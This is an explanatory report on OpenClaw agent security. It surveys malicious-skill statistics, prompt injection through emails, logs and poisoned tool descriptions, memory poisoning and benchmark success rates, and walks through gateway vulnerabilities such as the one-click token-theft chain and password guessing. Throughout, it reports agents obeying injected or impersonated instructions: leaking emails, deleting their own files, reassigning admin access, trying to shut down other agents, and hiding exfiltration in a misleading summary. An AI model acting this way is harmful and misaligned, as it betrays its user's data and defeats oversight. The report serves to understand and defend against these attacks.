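
- **Likely malice:** *ClawdPwned* judged public OpenClaw skills against OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications.
- **Malicious payloads:** the security company Bitdefender looked at OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks, as Unit 42 reports.
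- **Vulnerabilities:** *Agent Skills in the Wild* looked for weaknesses such as openings for prompt injection or data theft, whether or not the author intended harm.
- **Confirmed malice:** *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, which Bhardwaj cites, counted only entries that its authors had confirmed as malicious.
- **Suspicion after checking the context:** Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that scanners had already flagged and compared them with the surrounding GitHub projects.

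| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 OpenClaw skills | 49 likely malicious (1.9%) |
| Bitdefender | Early OpenClaw skills | About 17% with malicious payloads |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two other registries | 26.1% with a vulnerability |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 skills from several platforms | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
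| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills | 206 judged malicious by ClawScan (0.3%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged skill-and-project pairs, none from ClawHub | 15 still suspicious (0.52%) |

The 26.1 per cent and 0.16 per cent figures are compatible because a skill can be vulnerable without being malicious. For example, a skill may store an API key carelessly even though its author has no intention of stealing the key. The 26.1 per cent figure is also an estimate from a scanner whose precision, according to Bhardwaj, was 86.7 per cent, so roughly one in eight of its findings was wrong.

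The date of a scan also affects the rate it finds. Koi's count from the start of February works out at 12 per cent of the skills then on ClawHub, while *ClawdPwned* found 1.9 per cent in a sample of nearly the same size. *ClawdPwned* probably dates from slightly later in February, after ClawHub had begun deleting the ClawHavoc skills, because it gives OpenClaw's star count as over 141,000. Different definitions may also explain some of the gap. Bitdefender's 17 per cent comes from the same early wave as Koi's count and should not be used as a current rate.

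Even on a single registry, the share of skills that one scanner flags can change sharply. Around March, Holzbauer and colleagues recorded VirusTotal flags on 36.2 per cent of the ClawHub skills that had VirusTotal results. By the end of May, Koc and colleagues found flags on 7.75 per cent. The registry had grown several times over, and ClawHub may also have changed how it interpreted VirusTotal's output.

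The 0.52 per cent figure applies only to a high-risk sample of the 238,180 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected. They sampled 3,000 skills that both a Cisco scanner and a language model had rated as high risk, and were able to examine 2,887. They then used a language model to compare each skill with parts of its project's documentation and code. A command that looks alarming on its own may make sense in a project for managing servers.

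Two researchers also checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign. This supports the argument that scanners raise many false alarms when they examine a skill without its surrounding project. It does not show that the other 99.48 per cent were safe, because an attacker can put a malicious skill in a convincing project, as the attacker behind the Paperclip copies did.

### Skills that change after the scan

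A scanner can examine only the content it is given. In June, the security company AIR published a test skill that contained no malicious code but directed agents to an outside web page. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia, marked the skill as safe. Constantin (2026) explains in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR could change the page after the skill had passed its checks.

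The test collected only users' email addresses. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram ad, and that neither its GitHub stars nor its open-source reputation exposed it. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The weakness does not depend on AIR's figure, and money-radar's author had already used the same method to control its recommendations.

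ClawHub's daily rescans would not necessarily help when a skill fetches instructions from an outside page, because the page can change while the skill's files stay the same. A scanner could flag every such skill, but it would also flag many legitimate ones.

Criminals also get past scanners. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a fake Claude Code skill that installed a Windows password stealer was still on skills.sh in late November after passing three scans.

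### What a signature would prove

With signing, a publisher uses a private key to create a signature for a skill's files. Nora's software could then verify that the files came from someone with that key and had not changed since. In June, Koc and colleagues wrote that signing on ClawHub had been proposed but not yet implemented. For plug-ins, ClawHub may already provide a digest, which lets OpenClaw check that the downloaded file matches the registry's copy.

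Signing would help most where a registry links to files that somebody else can replace. If a project's owner changes their GitHub username, another person can sometimes register the old name and recreate the project, so the registry's link leads to the new person's files. A required signature from the original publisher would expose the replacement. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that depended on seven abandoned GitHub addresses. ClawHub reduces this risk by distributing its own copies.

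A signature does not show that a skill is safe. The ClawHavoc publishers could have signed their own malware, and the author of Nora's agenda skill could sign the bad update. Signing would have helped in the LiteLLM case only if the attackers had obtained the publishing credentials but not the signing key.

### What declared permissions would prove

*ClawdPwned* recommends that each skill have a permission manifest listing what it needs. A manifest for Nora's agenda skill might list "read calendar events" and "create documents". If it also listed access to her SSH keys, she would have a good reason not to install the skill.

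Such declarations are rare. Xiong and Zhang recorded 153,986 signs of privileged capabilities, and only 450 came from permissions that authors had declared in the designated fields. The rest came from the text.

A declaration shows only what the author claims. To limit a malicious skill, the framework has to block anything the declaration doesn't list. This is fairly simple for a script running in its own sandbox, but harder for written instructions, because the framework cannot reliably trace a tool call to the text that led to it. It could apply the agenda skill's limits to the whole task, but then the agent might be unable to email the agenda to the client.

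### What a formal check would prove

A formal check uses mathematical rules to establish what a program can do, instead of searching for known signs of an attack. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, assigns each skill a level of access to each resource: none, read, write or admin. If it reports a skill as safe, it has proved that the skill cannot exceed its declared access, within the behaviour that its formal model covers.

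SkillFortify raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. Its reported scores imply that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones. The benchmark drew partly on known attacks such as ClawHavoc, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the tool detects new ones. Bhardwaj also reports that the tool's analysis of how information flows through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

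A mail skill that legitimately needs to read and send messages could forward Nora's invoices to a stranger even if a correct proof showed that it stayed within its declared access. The proof also cannot establish how a model will interpret a paragraph of instructions.

Running a skill in a sandbox and recording its tool calls provides evidence of what it does. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate signal, but one that takes a lot of resources to produce for an entire registry. Zenity Labs found the Paperclip copies this way, but a skill like AIR's could pass this check if its author changed the outside page a day after the test.

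## Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Any of the emails, web pages and documents that Nora's agent reads every day can contain a prompt injection, and vetting add-ons does not prevent this. The attacker only needs to get text into the model's input, which doesn't require malware or a stolen token.

### Why a model has no firm line between data and instructions

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's gateway combines the chat history, skills and permitted tools into one input. Emails and web pages enter that input as tool results. The model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and produces its next output from the whole sequence.

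Labels in the model's input mark which parts came from the framework, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give a tool's text less authority than the user's. But this is a learned tendency that code doesn't enforce, so it can hold for thousands of emails and then fail on one with unfamiliar wording.

Databases once had a similar problem. A visitor could type a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written website would paste it into its own command and run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to receive instructions separately from the text they read.

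A strict separation would also make the agent less useful. If a client writes "Could we do Friday instead?", Nora may want her agent to act on it. Whether the agent should follow a request in an email depends on who wrote it, what they are asking for and what Nora would want. The model has to infer this largely from text that an attacker could have written.

### One email, from arrival to theft

Suppose a stranger emails Nora to ask what a new website would cost. The stranger adds a paragraph below the question in white text on a white background. In it, the stranger poses as the firm's bookkeeper and tells the assistant that it must send last month's invoices to an outside accountant before answering any new enquiry.

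1. **Arrival:** the mail server accepts the message, which contains no malware.
2. **Reading:** the inbox skill starts its morning run. The mail connector uses Nora's token to fetch the message and converts it to plain text. This removes the colours, so the hidden paragraph now looks like the rest of the email.
3. **Decision:** the model treats the paragraph as office procedure. It returns a tool call that searches the mailbox for last month's invoices.
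4. **Collection:** the framework runs the search and adds the invoices to the conversation.
5. **Exit:** the model returns another tool call, which emails the invoices to the "accountant". The token's scope includes sending mail, so the server delivers the message.
6. **Report:** the agent tells Nora that it has sorted 14 messages and answered one enquiry.

Every program in this chain worked as its developers intended, so OpenClaw's maintainers would not classify the theft as a vulnerability. Nora could find the stolen invoices in her sent mail, unless the hidden paragraph also contained an instruction to delete that copy. Her token permits the agent to delete it.

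The individual steps of an attack rarely look alarming. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers more than 1,200 rounds of attacks on OpenClaw and related agents. The agents often treated requests to list folders or probe a network as ordinary troubleshooting, although an attacker would do the same to prepare a theft. Searching for invoices is even more ordinary in Nora's job.

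The agent could also leak the data without using email, by putting it in the description of a calendar invitation and adding an outside guest, or by posting it in a chat channel that a client can read.

### Where hostile text can enter

| Entry point | Who can write there | Why Nora's agent would read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Anyone who knows her address | To sort the inbox |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | To research something for a client |
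| Group chats | Every member, and the author of anything a member forwards | To catch up on news |
| Shared documents and code | Anyone who can edit them or propose a change | To summarise a brief or the week's changes |
| Logs | Anyone who can make a program record their words | To find out why a client's website is slow |
| Tool descriptions | The connector's developer | The framework loads them automatically |

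*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with systematising the web version of the attack in 2023, when they hid commands in a page's source code. It also finds OpenClaw's keyword-based protections inadequate because an attacker can reword an instruction.

Forwarded chat messages are a risk even when the sender is a friend. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) gives the example of a forwarded "Good morning" greeting with an attack hidden in it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent has to read the decrypted message.

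Logs are an easily overlooked source of hostile instructions because they seem to be the firm's own data. A web server usually records the address each visitor requests, and a visitor can put an instruction in that address. If Nora later asks her agent to diagnose the client's website, the model reads that instruction among thousands of harmless entries.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

When Nora's agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it accepts. The framework passes this list to the model so that it can choose a tool. The server's developer can therefore put text into the model's input before the agent has used any of them.

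Suppose the repository connector offers a tool that lists recent changes. The tool's description could include an instruction to first read a certain settings file and copy its contents into a parameter called "notes". The agent would then read Nora's keys from her disk and send them to the connector as part of a normal request. Nora would see only that the agent had listed some changes.

A poisoned description can also affect how the model uses tools from other suppliers. The repository connector's description could include an instruction to copy all outgoing emails to a certain address for "compliance", and the model might follow it when using the mail connector. A remote server can change its descriptions after Nora has approved it.

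Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, tested a similar attack on coding agents. They hid a hostile instruction in the body of a skill and compared results with and without an attacker-written sentence in the skill's description, which the agent loads at the start. Averaged over three models, the agents carried out the instruction in 38.7 per cent of cases without the extra sentence and 52.8 per cent with it. The paper's text gives a smaller increase, 10.6 percentage points instead of 14.1.

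The extra sentence also made warnings less effective. When the agent's base instructions prohibited the action, the rate was 26.1 per cent without the sentence and 43.7 per cent with it. Descriptions therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the longer files they accompany, although users rarely have a reason to read either.

### How memory delays an attack

An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's input. Persistent memory removes this limit. OpenClaw's agents keep long-term notes in MEMORY.md and write daily logs, and they can search both. Other files contain the agents' operating instructions, their personalities and facts about their users. The agents can edit all of these files.

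An attacker can poison the agent's memory through text the agent reads. Suppose an email tells Nora's agent that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves the new number in its notes. Three weeks later, Nora asks it to prepare a payment, and it uses the saved number. The email is no longer in the conversation, so the model has little evidence that the number came from a stranger. Deleting the email would not remove the number, because the note is in a separate file.

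OpenClaw may prompt the agent to save text from a hostile email. Before it compresses a long conversation, it asks the agent to write down anything important, and an attacker can label the email's text as important.

Palo Alto Networks argued in January that OpenClaw stored web text, users' commands and the output of skills in the same way, without levels of trust or expiry dates. An attacker could therefore split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages for the agent to combine later. The company described this attack but did not measure how often it works.

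*AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents a benchmark with 30 cases for each of five targets: the memory file, the operating instructions, the personality file, the user profile and skills. It scores "inject" and "trigger" separately, which presumably means getting hostile text into a file and getting the agent to act on it later. Average success rates on OpenClaw exceeded 60 per cent for both.

Nvidia's NemoClaw had lower but still high averages of 56.2 and 50.9 per cent. Some remaining risk is unsurprising, since restricting file and network access does not verify whether a note in the agent's memory is true. Claude Code was more resistant, with a rate above 20 per cent, but it also had much less functionality than OpenClaw.

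### The "Agents of Chaos" study

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reported what happened when people spent two weeks trying to manipulate OpenClaw agents. The team ran six agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them Discord, email, file storage and unrestricted shell access. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers took part, and the team encouraged them to break the agents. These were some of the main failures:

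- **Disclosed emails:** a researcher who did not own the agent Ash invented an urgent problem. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
- **A reworded request:** the agent Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email. It then returned the whole email, including the number, to a researcher who asked for the message instead.
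- **A false owner:** a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the existing channel by checking the user ID. In a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and settings files and reassigned administrative access.
- **An editable constitution:** a researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and to save a link to them in its memory. He later added "holidays" with special rules to the linked document. Ash followed them, tried to make other agents shut down and shared the link with another agent without prompting.

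The constitution was stored outside the system. After Ash had saved the link to it, the researcher could change Ash's behaviour by editing the document, without touching Ash's memory again.

The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash refused more than 14 variations of overt prompt injection, including encoded commands, instructions inside an image and fake administrator tags. But it obeyed the constitution, which looked like a joint project. An agent that resists crude attacks in a test may still follow a plausible request.

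The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The team did not try to estimate rates and did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

Some details are also uncertain, such as how long a conversation loop between two agents lasted. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives at least nine days, while Shapira's website for the paper gives about one hour. The shorter figure is probably more accurate, because the team built the website with a coding agent that checked the case studies against the session logs.

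### Steinberger's reply

Steinberger objected in a post on OpenClaw's website that the researchers had tested with administrator rights, broad shell access, guardrails disabled and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He added that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent".

Shapira and colleagues concede much of this in the revised paper. They now state that the unrestricted shell access departed from the default settings and that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people reach an agent through a channel such as Discord. They call the set-up a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

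The reply largely rebuts the disclosed emails and the false owner as evidence, at least about an agent with one user, because the default pairing check would keep a stranger from chatting with Nora's agent. Both cases are still a useful warning for companies that share an agent among colleagues.

The complaint about guardrails is weaker, because only some of the agents had administrator rights and OpenClaw's defaults, at least by early May, also left the sandbox and command approvals off. The virtual machines kept the agents away from personal files, so in that respect the study was safer than an ordinary installation on Nora's laptop.

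Part of the constitution attack could also work against an agent with a single trusted user. The researcher needed to chat with Ash to plant the link, but a single-user agent can still save a link to a document that other people edit. If Nora's agent saved a link to a client's project brief, anyone who could edit the brief could try the same attack.

An attack by email is more likely to get through, because pairing does not cover email. A researcher who was not the agents' owner emailed Doug and Mira, the agents that used Claude, and asked them to remember all their conversations with her. Both started a memory file about her that grew with each exchange. She then sent about ten messages with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, which overloaded the mail server. The harm was modest, but the agents had written to their own memory at an outsider's request, which is the first step in poisoning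 it.

### Success rates on OpenClaw

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often these attacks succeed. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with each of six models. Without the paper's added defence, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83 per cent of the attacks and DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 17 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence about prompt injection, because in most scenarios the user gives the agent a harmful order directly. In one, the user asks it to decode and run a disguised command. In another, the user asks for a system log outside the agent's working folder, which a trusted operator might have good reason to want.

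In one indirect injection that the paper highlights, the agent was asked to summarise a file containing an instruction to send the computer's environment variables, which often include keys, to an attacker's server. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused to follow the instruction, while Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 followed it. GPT-5.3 Codex gave mixed results.

*LivePI* (2026) focuses on indirect injection and uses a more realistic set-up. It ran OpenClaw version 2026.3.24 on a rented server with a shell, web access, email and three group-chat services. OpenClaw had working credentials for an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. One of the attacker's goals was to make the agent turn off the server's firewall and automatic updates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists the success rates for five models, four of which Shan and colleagues also tested.

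| Model | Blocked in Shan and colleagues' 47 scenarios | Response to their hidden instruction | Attack success in LivePI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | Refused | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | Carried it out | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | Mixed | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | Carried it out | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in both tests, but the ranking of the other models differed. Kimi K2.5 blocked far fewer of the 47 scenarios than GPT-5.3 Codex and obeyed the hidden instruction, but it was more resistant than GPT-5.3 Codex in LivePI. A single hidden instruction is too little evidence to rank models, and refusing a harmful order from the user is a different skill from ignoring one in an email.

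In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues argue that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to a language model, so prompt injection is a structural feature and not a bug that developers can fix. They are right that models offer no guarantee, but "indistinguishable" is too strong. In LivePI, one model resisted nearly three times as well as another in the same framework, and operators choose the model.

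### Success rates for hostile skills

Skill-Inject measures how agents respond to hostile instructions inside skills. Each of its 202 test cases pairs an injection with an ordinary task. The researchers ran them on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, coding agents that load skills much as OpenClaw does.

In 76 cases the injection was obviously harmful, such as an order to encrypt the user's documents and send the password to an attacker. The share of single attempts that succeeded in these cases ranged from 8.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3 per cent against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The rate against Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model than Haiku, was 15.9 per cent, so more capable models are not always safer.

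The other 126 cases used instructions that would be acceptable in some companies. For example, a presentation skill told the agent to back up each file to a "central server". Without a policy on such backups, agents carried out 41 to 79 per cent of these instructions, depending on the model. Not every successful attack was clearly a mistake by the agent, because a company might want the backup. When a policy prohibited the action, the rates generally fell, but some attacks still succeeded.

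An attacker can also try different versions of an injection. The researchers tried each obvious injection in five different places in a skill. On GPT-5.2, at least one version worked for 38.9 per cent of injections, compared with 18.3 per cent for single attempts. The two figures come from different sets of injections, so the increase is only approximate. Changing the user's task made little difference, which helps attackers because they usually can't know what the user will ask for.

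### Newer models

The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and some newer ones are much more resistant. Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5 in the model's July 2026 system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

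This is progress, but the browser result applies to Anthropic's own software. Nora's agent might call the same model through OpenClaw, with different tools and without the protections that Anthropic builds into its browser agent. Or she might have chosen a cheaper or older model.

Attack success rates can vary widely with the setting, even for the same model. Citing the February system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

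### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The formula gives these results:

- **10 attempts:** 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38 per cent
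- **100 attempts:** 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99 per cent

Gray Swan measured attack success rates of 33.6 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after 100. These rates are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent, because some attacks almost never work on a given task, however often the attacker repeats them, while others work quickly. Even so, a model that resisted more than 95 per cent of single attempts failed in most cases when the attacker could try 100 times. A stranger can email Nora as many attempts as he likes unless something blocks him.

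An attacker can also send the same email to many people. For Opus 5, a 2.0 per cent success rate after 15 attempts means the average rate per attempt is between about 0.13 and 2.0 per cent. If the same rates applied to 10,000 agents that each read one hostile email, the attacker could expect between about 13 and 200 successes without knowing in advance which agents would obey.

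## Flaws in framework code and agents exposed to the internet

A bug in the gateway's code can give an attacker the same mail, files and tokens as a successful prompt injection. Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, but an attacker can exploit a code bug without involving the model, so choosing a more resistant model doesn't protect against these bugs.

Most of these bugs are of kinds that programmers have known for decades, but they are more serious here because the program holds credentials and private data. If Nora's gateway fails to check a password, a stranger can read her mail, alter clients' code and run commands on her laptop. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points out that the attacker inherits whatever access the agent already has.

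Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 security advisories that people filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system concerned:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 |
| Chat channels | 119 |
| Checks on commands | 77 |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 |
| Sandbox | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 |
| The model's input | 11 |
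| Everything else | 6 |

The gateway connections also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. Few advisories concern the model's input, partly because the maintainers close most reports of prompt injection.

### Callers that the code failed to check

In February, the security company AISLE reported a critical flaw in the extension that lets people phone the agent. The extension compared the end of the caller's number with a list of approved numbers and also accepted callers with no number. An anonymous caller could therefore reach the agent and its tools, according to Fort in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*.

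Other chat channels had similar flaws. Operators could list the Twitch users allowed to contact the agent, but the code did not enforce the list. The Nextcloud Talk channel identified people by their display names, which anyone can change.

Each of the 15 channels that Suwansathit and colleagues examined had separate code for deciding who may write to the agent, so the maintainers had 15 chances to get it wrong. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, which covers the period to mid-March, counts more than 60 ways around the lists of approved senders. Such flaws still turn up. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) recorded a missing authorisation check in OpenClaw's Slack component and rated it as high severity. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a vulnerability.)

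### Connections that only look local

CertiK also found that the gateway treated a connection from its own computer as proof of identity. Outside traffic can arrive from that computer, so this is reasonable only if all such connections come from Nora's own programs.

It can come through a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from visitors on the internet and passes them on to the gateway, which then treats every visitor as local. It can also come through Nora's browser, which runs code from each website she visits. Browsers let that code open a WebSocket, a type of two-way connection, to programs on her laptop, and rely on the receiving program to check which website the connection came from.

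NemoClaw, which was built to make OpenClaw safer, has had a similar problem. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes how a website could reach a user's copy of Ollama, a program for running models locally. NemoClaw had set Ollama, which requires no login, to accept connections from other machines, and this setting also turned off a check that normally blocks websites.

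An attacker could then change the template that turns each conversation into the model's input, adding instructions hidden from both the user and the agent. When ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) covered the flaw on 25 August, Nvidia had fixed it for macOS and Linux but not for Windows. Updating fixes the flaw but may not remove a template that an attacker has already changed.

### Commands that differ from what the framework checked

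An operator can give OpenClaw a list of approved commands. The framework compares the text of each command with the list, but the shell then interprets that text by its own, more complicated rules. The shell may join two lines into one, accept an abbreviated option or run a second command hidden inside quotation marks.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of bypasses to the assumption that a program can identify a command from its wording. Fixing one bypass leaves that assumption in place, so researchers keep finding new bypasses.

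CertiK found that OpenClaw did not tie an approved command to a particular file, so an operator could presumably approve one script and have a different one run. In versions before 2026.6.5, mismatched settings on the gateway and a connected device could also let a less trusted caller exceed their permissions. NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists this flaw as medium severity.

### Sandboxes and limits that don't carry over

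OpenClaw commonly uses Docker, a container program, as its sandbox. Some of the container's settings, such as which folders it can access, came from the agent's own tool calls, so a manipulated model could try to loosen its own restrictions. Suwansathit and colleagues add that OpenClaw did not enforce the isolation itself, so the sandbox's strength depended on how the operator had configured Docker.

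Limits can also stop applying partway through a task. An agent may start a second session to do part of the work, and CertiK found cases in which that session did not inherit the sandbox. If the firm lets Tom use the agent only inside a sandbox, but his session can start another one outside it, he can get past the limit just by asking for help with a task.

### CVE-2026-25253: one click on a link

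The best-known OpenClaw vulnerability combined several of these mistakes. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes it in a post of 1 February. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running commands of the attacker's choice on somebody else's computer. The attack went as follows:

1. The victim visited a malicious web page.
2. The page opened OpenClaw's control panel, the browser page for managing a gateway, through a link that contained the address of the attacker's server.
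3. The panel accepted this address as its new gateway, connected at once and sent the victim's gateway token.
4. Code on the malicious page used the token to connect to the real gateway on the victim's computer. The gateway did not check which website the connection came from.
5. The token carried administrator rights, so the attacker could switch off approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and run anything.

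The whole sequence took milliseconds. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that keeping the gateway off the internet did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the connection. The sandbox and approval prompts did not help either, since anyone with the token could turn them off.

All versions up to 2026.1.24-1 were vulnerable. The fix made the control panel ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. depthfirst advised users to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak, because updating does not cancel stolen tokens. At least one other researcher had found the same bug. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, links to a second write-up by the security company Ethiack.

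### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a browser tab

On 26 February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described another way for a website to take over a local gateway. In this attack, known as ClawJacked, code on the website connected to the gateway and guessed its password, so the attacker didn't need a stolen token.

The gateway normally limited failed logins, but it exempted connections from its own computer and did not log their failures. Oasis Security made hundreds of guesses a second. After a correct guess, the attack code registered itself as a trusted device. The gateway approved the registration without the user's confirmation because the request looked local. The attacker could then give the agent instructions, read its settings and logs, and run commands on connected devices.

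The attack depended on a guessable password, so Oasis Security's claim that any website could do this to a developer's agent is too broad. At 500 guesses a second, an attacker could try 100,000 common passwords in 200 seconds, but trying every possible value of a random 128-bit token would take about 10²⁸ years. Many users probably had weak passwords, though, since OpenClaw accepted even a single letter.

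The maintainers rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. At the start of the month, depthfirst had already reported that the gateway accepted connections from any website. The fix depthfirst described stopped the control panel from leaking its token, but ClawJacked suggests that websites could still connect to the gateway afterwards.

### Claw Chain: four flaws behind the sandbox

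*Claw Chain* (15 May 2026), by the data security company Cyera, covers four flaws that the company reported to the maintainers in April. Each has a severity score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Cause | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | The sandbox checked where a file was before writing to it, and an attacker could redirect the write in between | Changes to files outside the sandbox | 9.6 |
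| CVE-2026-44115 | The command check saw only the names of environment variables, which the shell then replaced with their values | Exposed keys and tokens | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | The gateway believed a program that labelled itself as acting for the owner | Control of the gateway's settings and scheduled tasks | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | The same gap between check and use, when reading a file | Access to files outside the sandbox | 7.7 |

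An attacker first needed a foothold inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious plug-in or a prompt injection. The attacker could then read credentials, gain the owner's privileges and leave a back door on the host computer. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that version 2026.4.22 fixed the flaws.

The two file flaws affected OpenShell, an optional sandbox, so they mattered most to operators who had confined their agents. Nora runs her agent on her laptop without a sandbox. If an attacker manipulates the agent, it can already read and change her files, so the attacker would not need either flaw.

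The number of gateways on the public internet is a poor measure of how many people these flaws put at risk, though Cyera presents it as the measure. The attack comes through what the agent reads or installs, so it can reach a gateway that no scanner can see. Many of the visible gateways also did not use OpenShell.

### How gateways end up on the internet

People want to reach their agent from anywhere, so many rent a cheap server and change the gateway's local-only default to open it to the internet. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security ratings company Bitsight, reports that the control panel does not work over an unencrypted outside connection. Frustrated users then either put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway, which can leave it with no login, or enable a setting that skips the device check.

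On 25 January, a researcher reported finding hundreds of exposed control panels. According to MITRE (2026), the researcher could read credentials for connected services and, by chatting with an agent, gain full control of the container it ran in.

Attackers look for these gateways too. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy gateway, who saw the first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the AI and attacked the gateway's programming interface directly.

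### Counts of exposed gateways

Several companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw, with very different results:

- **By page title:** Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages with the title of the control panel.
- **By daily scan:** Cruz scanned OpenClaw's default port (the numbered entry point on which a program accepts connections) every day and added up all the different instances.
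- **By running total:** SecurityScorecard published a live count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported an early figure, and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, a later one.
- **By recent response:** CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, used Censys data to count instances that had responded within about a day.

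| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Control panels visible to Censys |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Every instance that Cruz saw on at least one of 13 days |
| 40,214 | About 9 February | SecurityScorecard's early total, at 28,663 internet addresses |
| Over 135,000 | 12 February | SecurityScorecard's later total |
| 63,070 | 31 March | Instances live that day on four ports, according to CyberDesserts |
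| About 65,000 | May | Results from the search engine Shodan, cited by Cyera |
| About 180,000 | May | Results from the search engine ZoomEye, cited by Cyera |

Another reported total, about 245,000, equals the sum of the Shodan and ZoomEye figures. It is not a valid count because both search engines scan the same internet and must have found many of the same gateways.

Cruz's figure is a total for a fortnight in which people were setting up servers, trying OpenClaw and deleting it, so fewer than 30,000 instances may have been online on any one day. SecurityScorecard's count more than tripled within days, and the company attributed the growth to new users. Part of the growth could also have come from the scan finding instances that were already online, because it had only just started when the first figures came out.

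CyberDesserts compares 135,000 in February with 63,070 in March and concludes that exposure fell by 53 per cent. Some operators probably closed their gateways after the bad publicity. But the two figures come from different companies, and CyberDesserts offers little evidence that they used the same method, other than the similar size of their results. A drop measured by the same scanner using the same query would be much more convincing.

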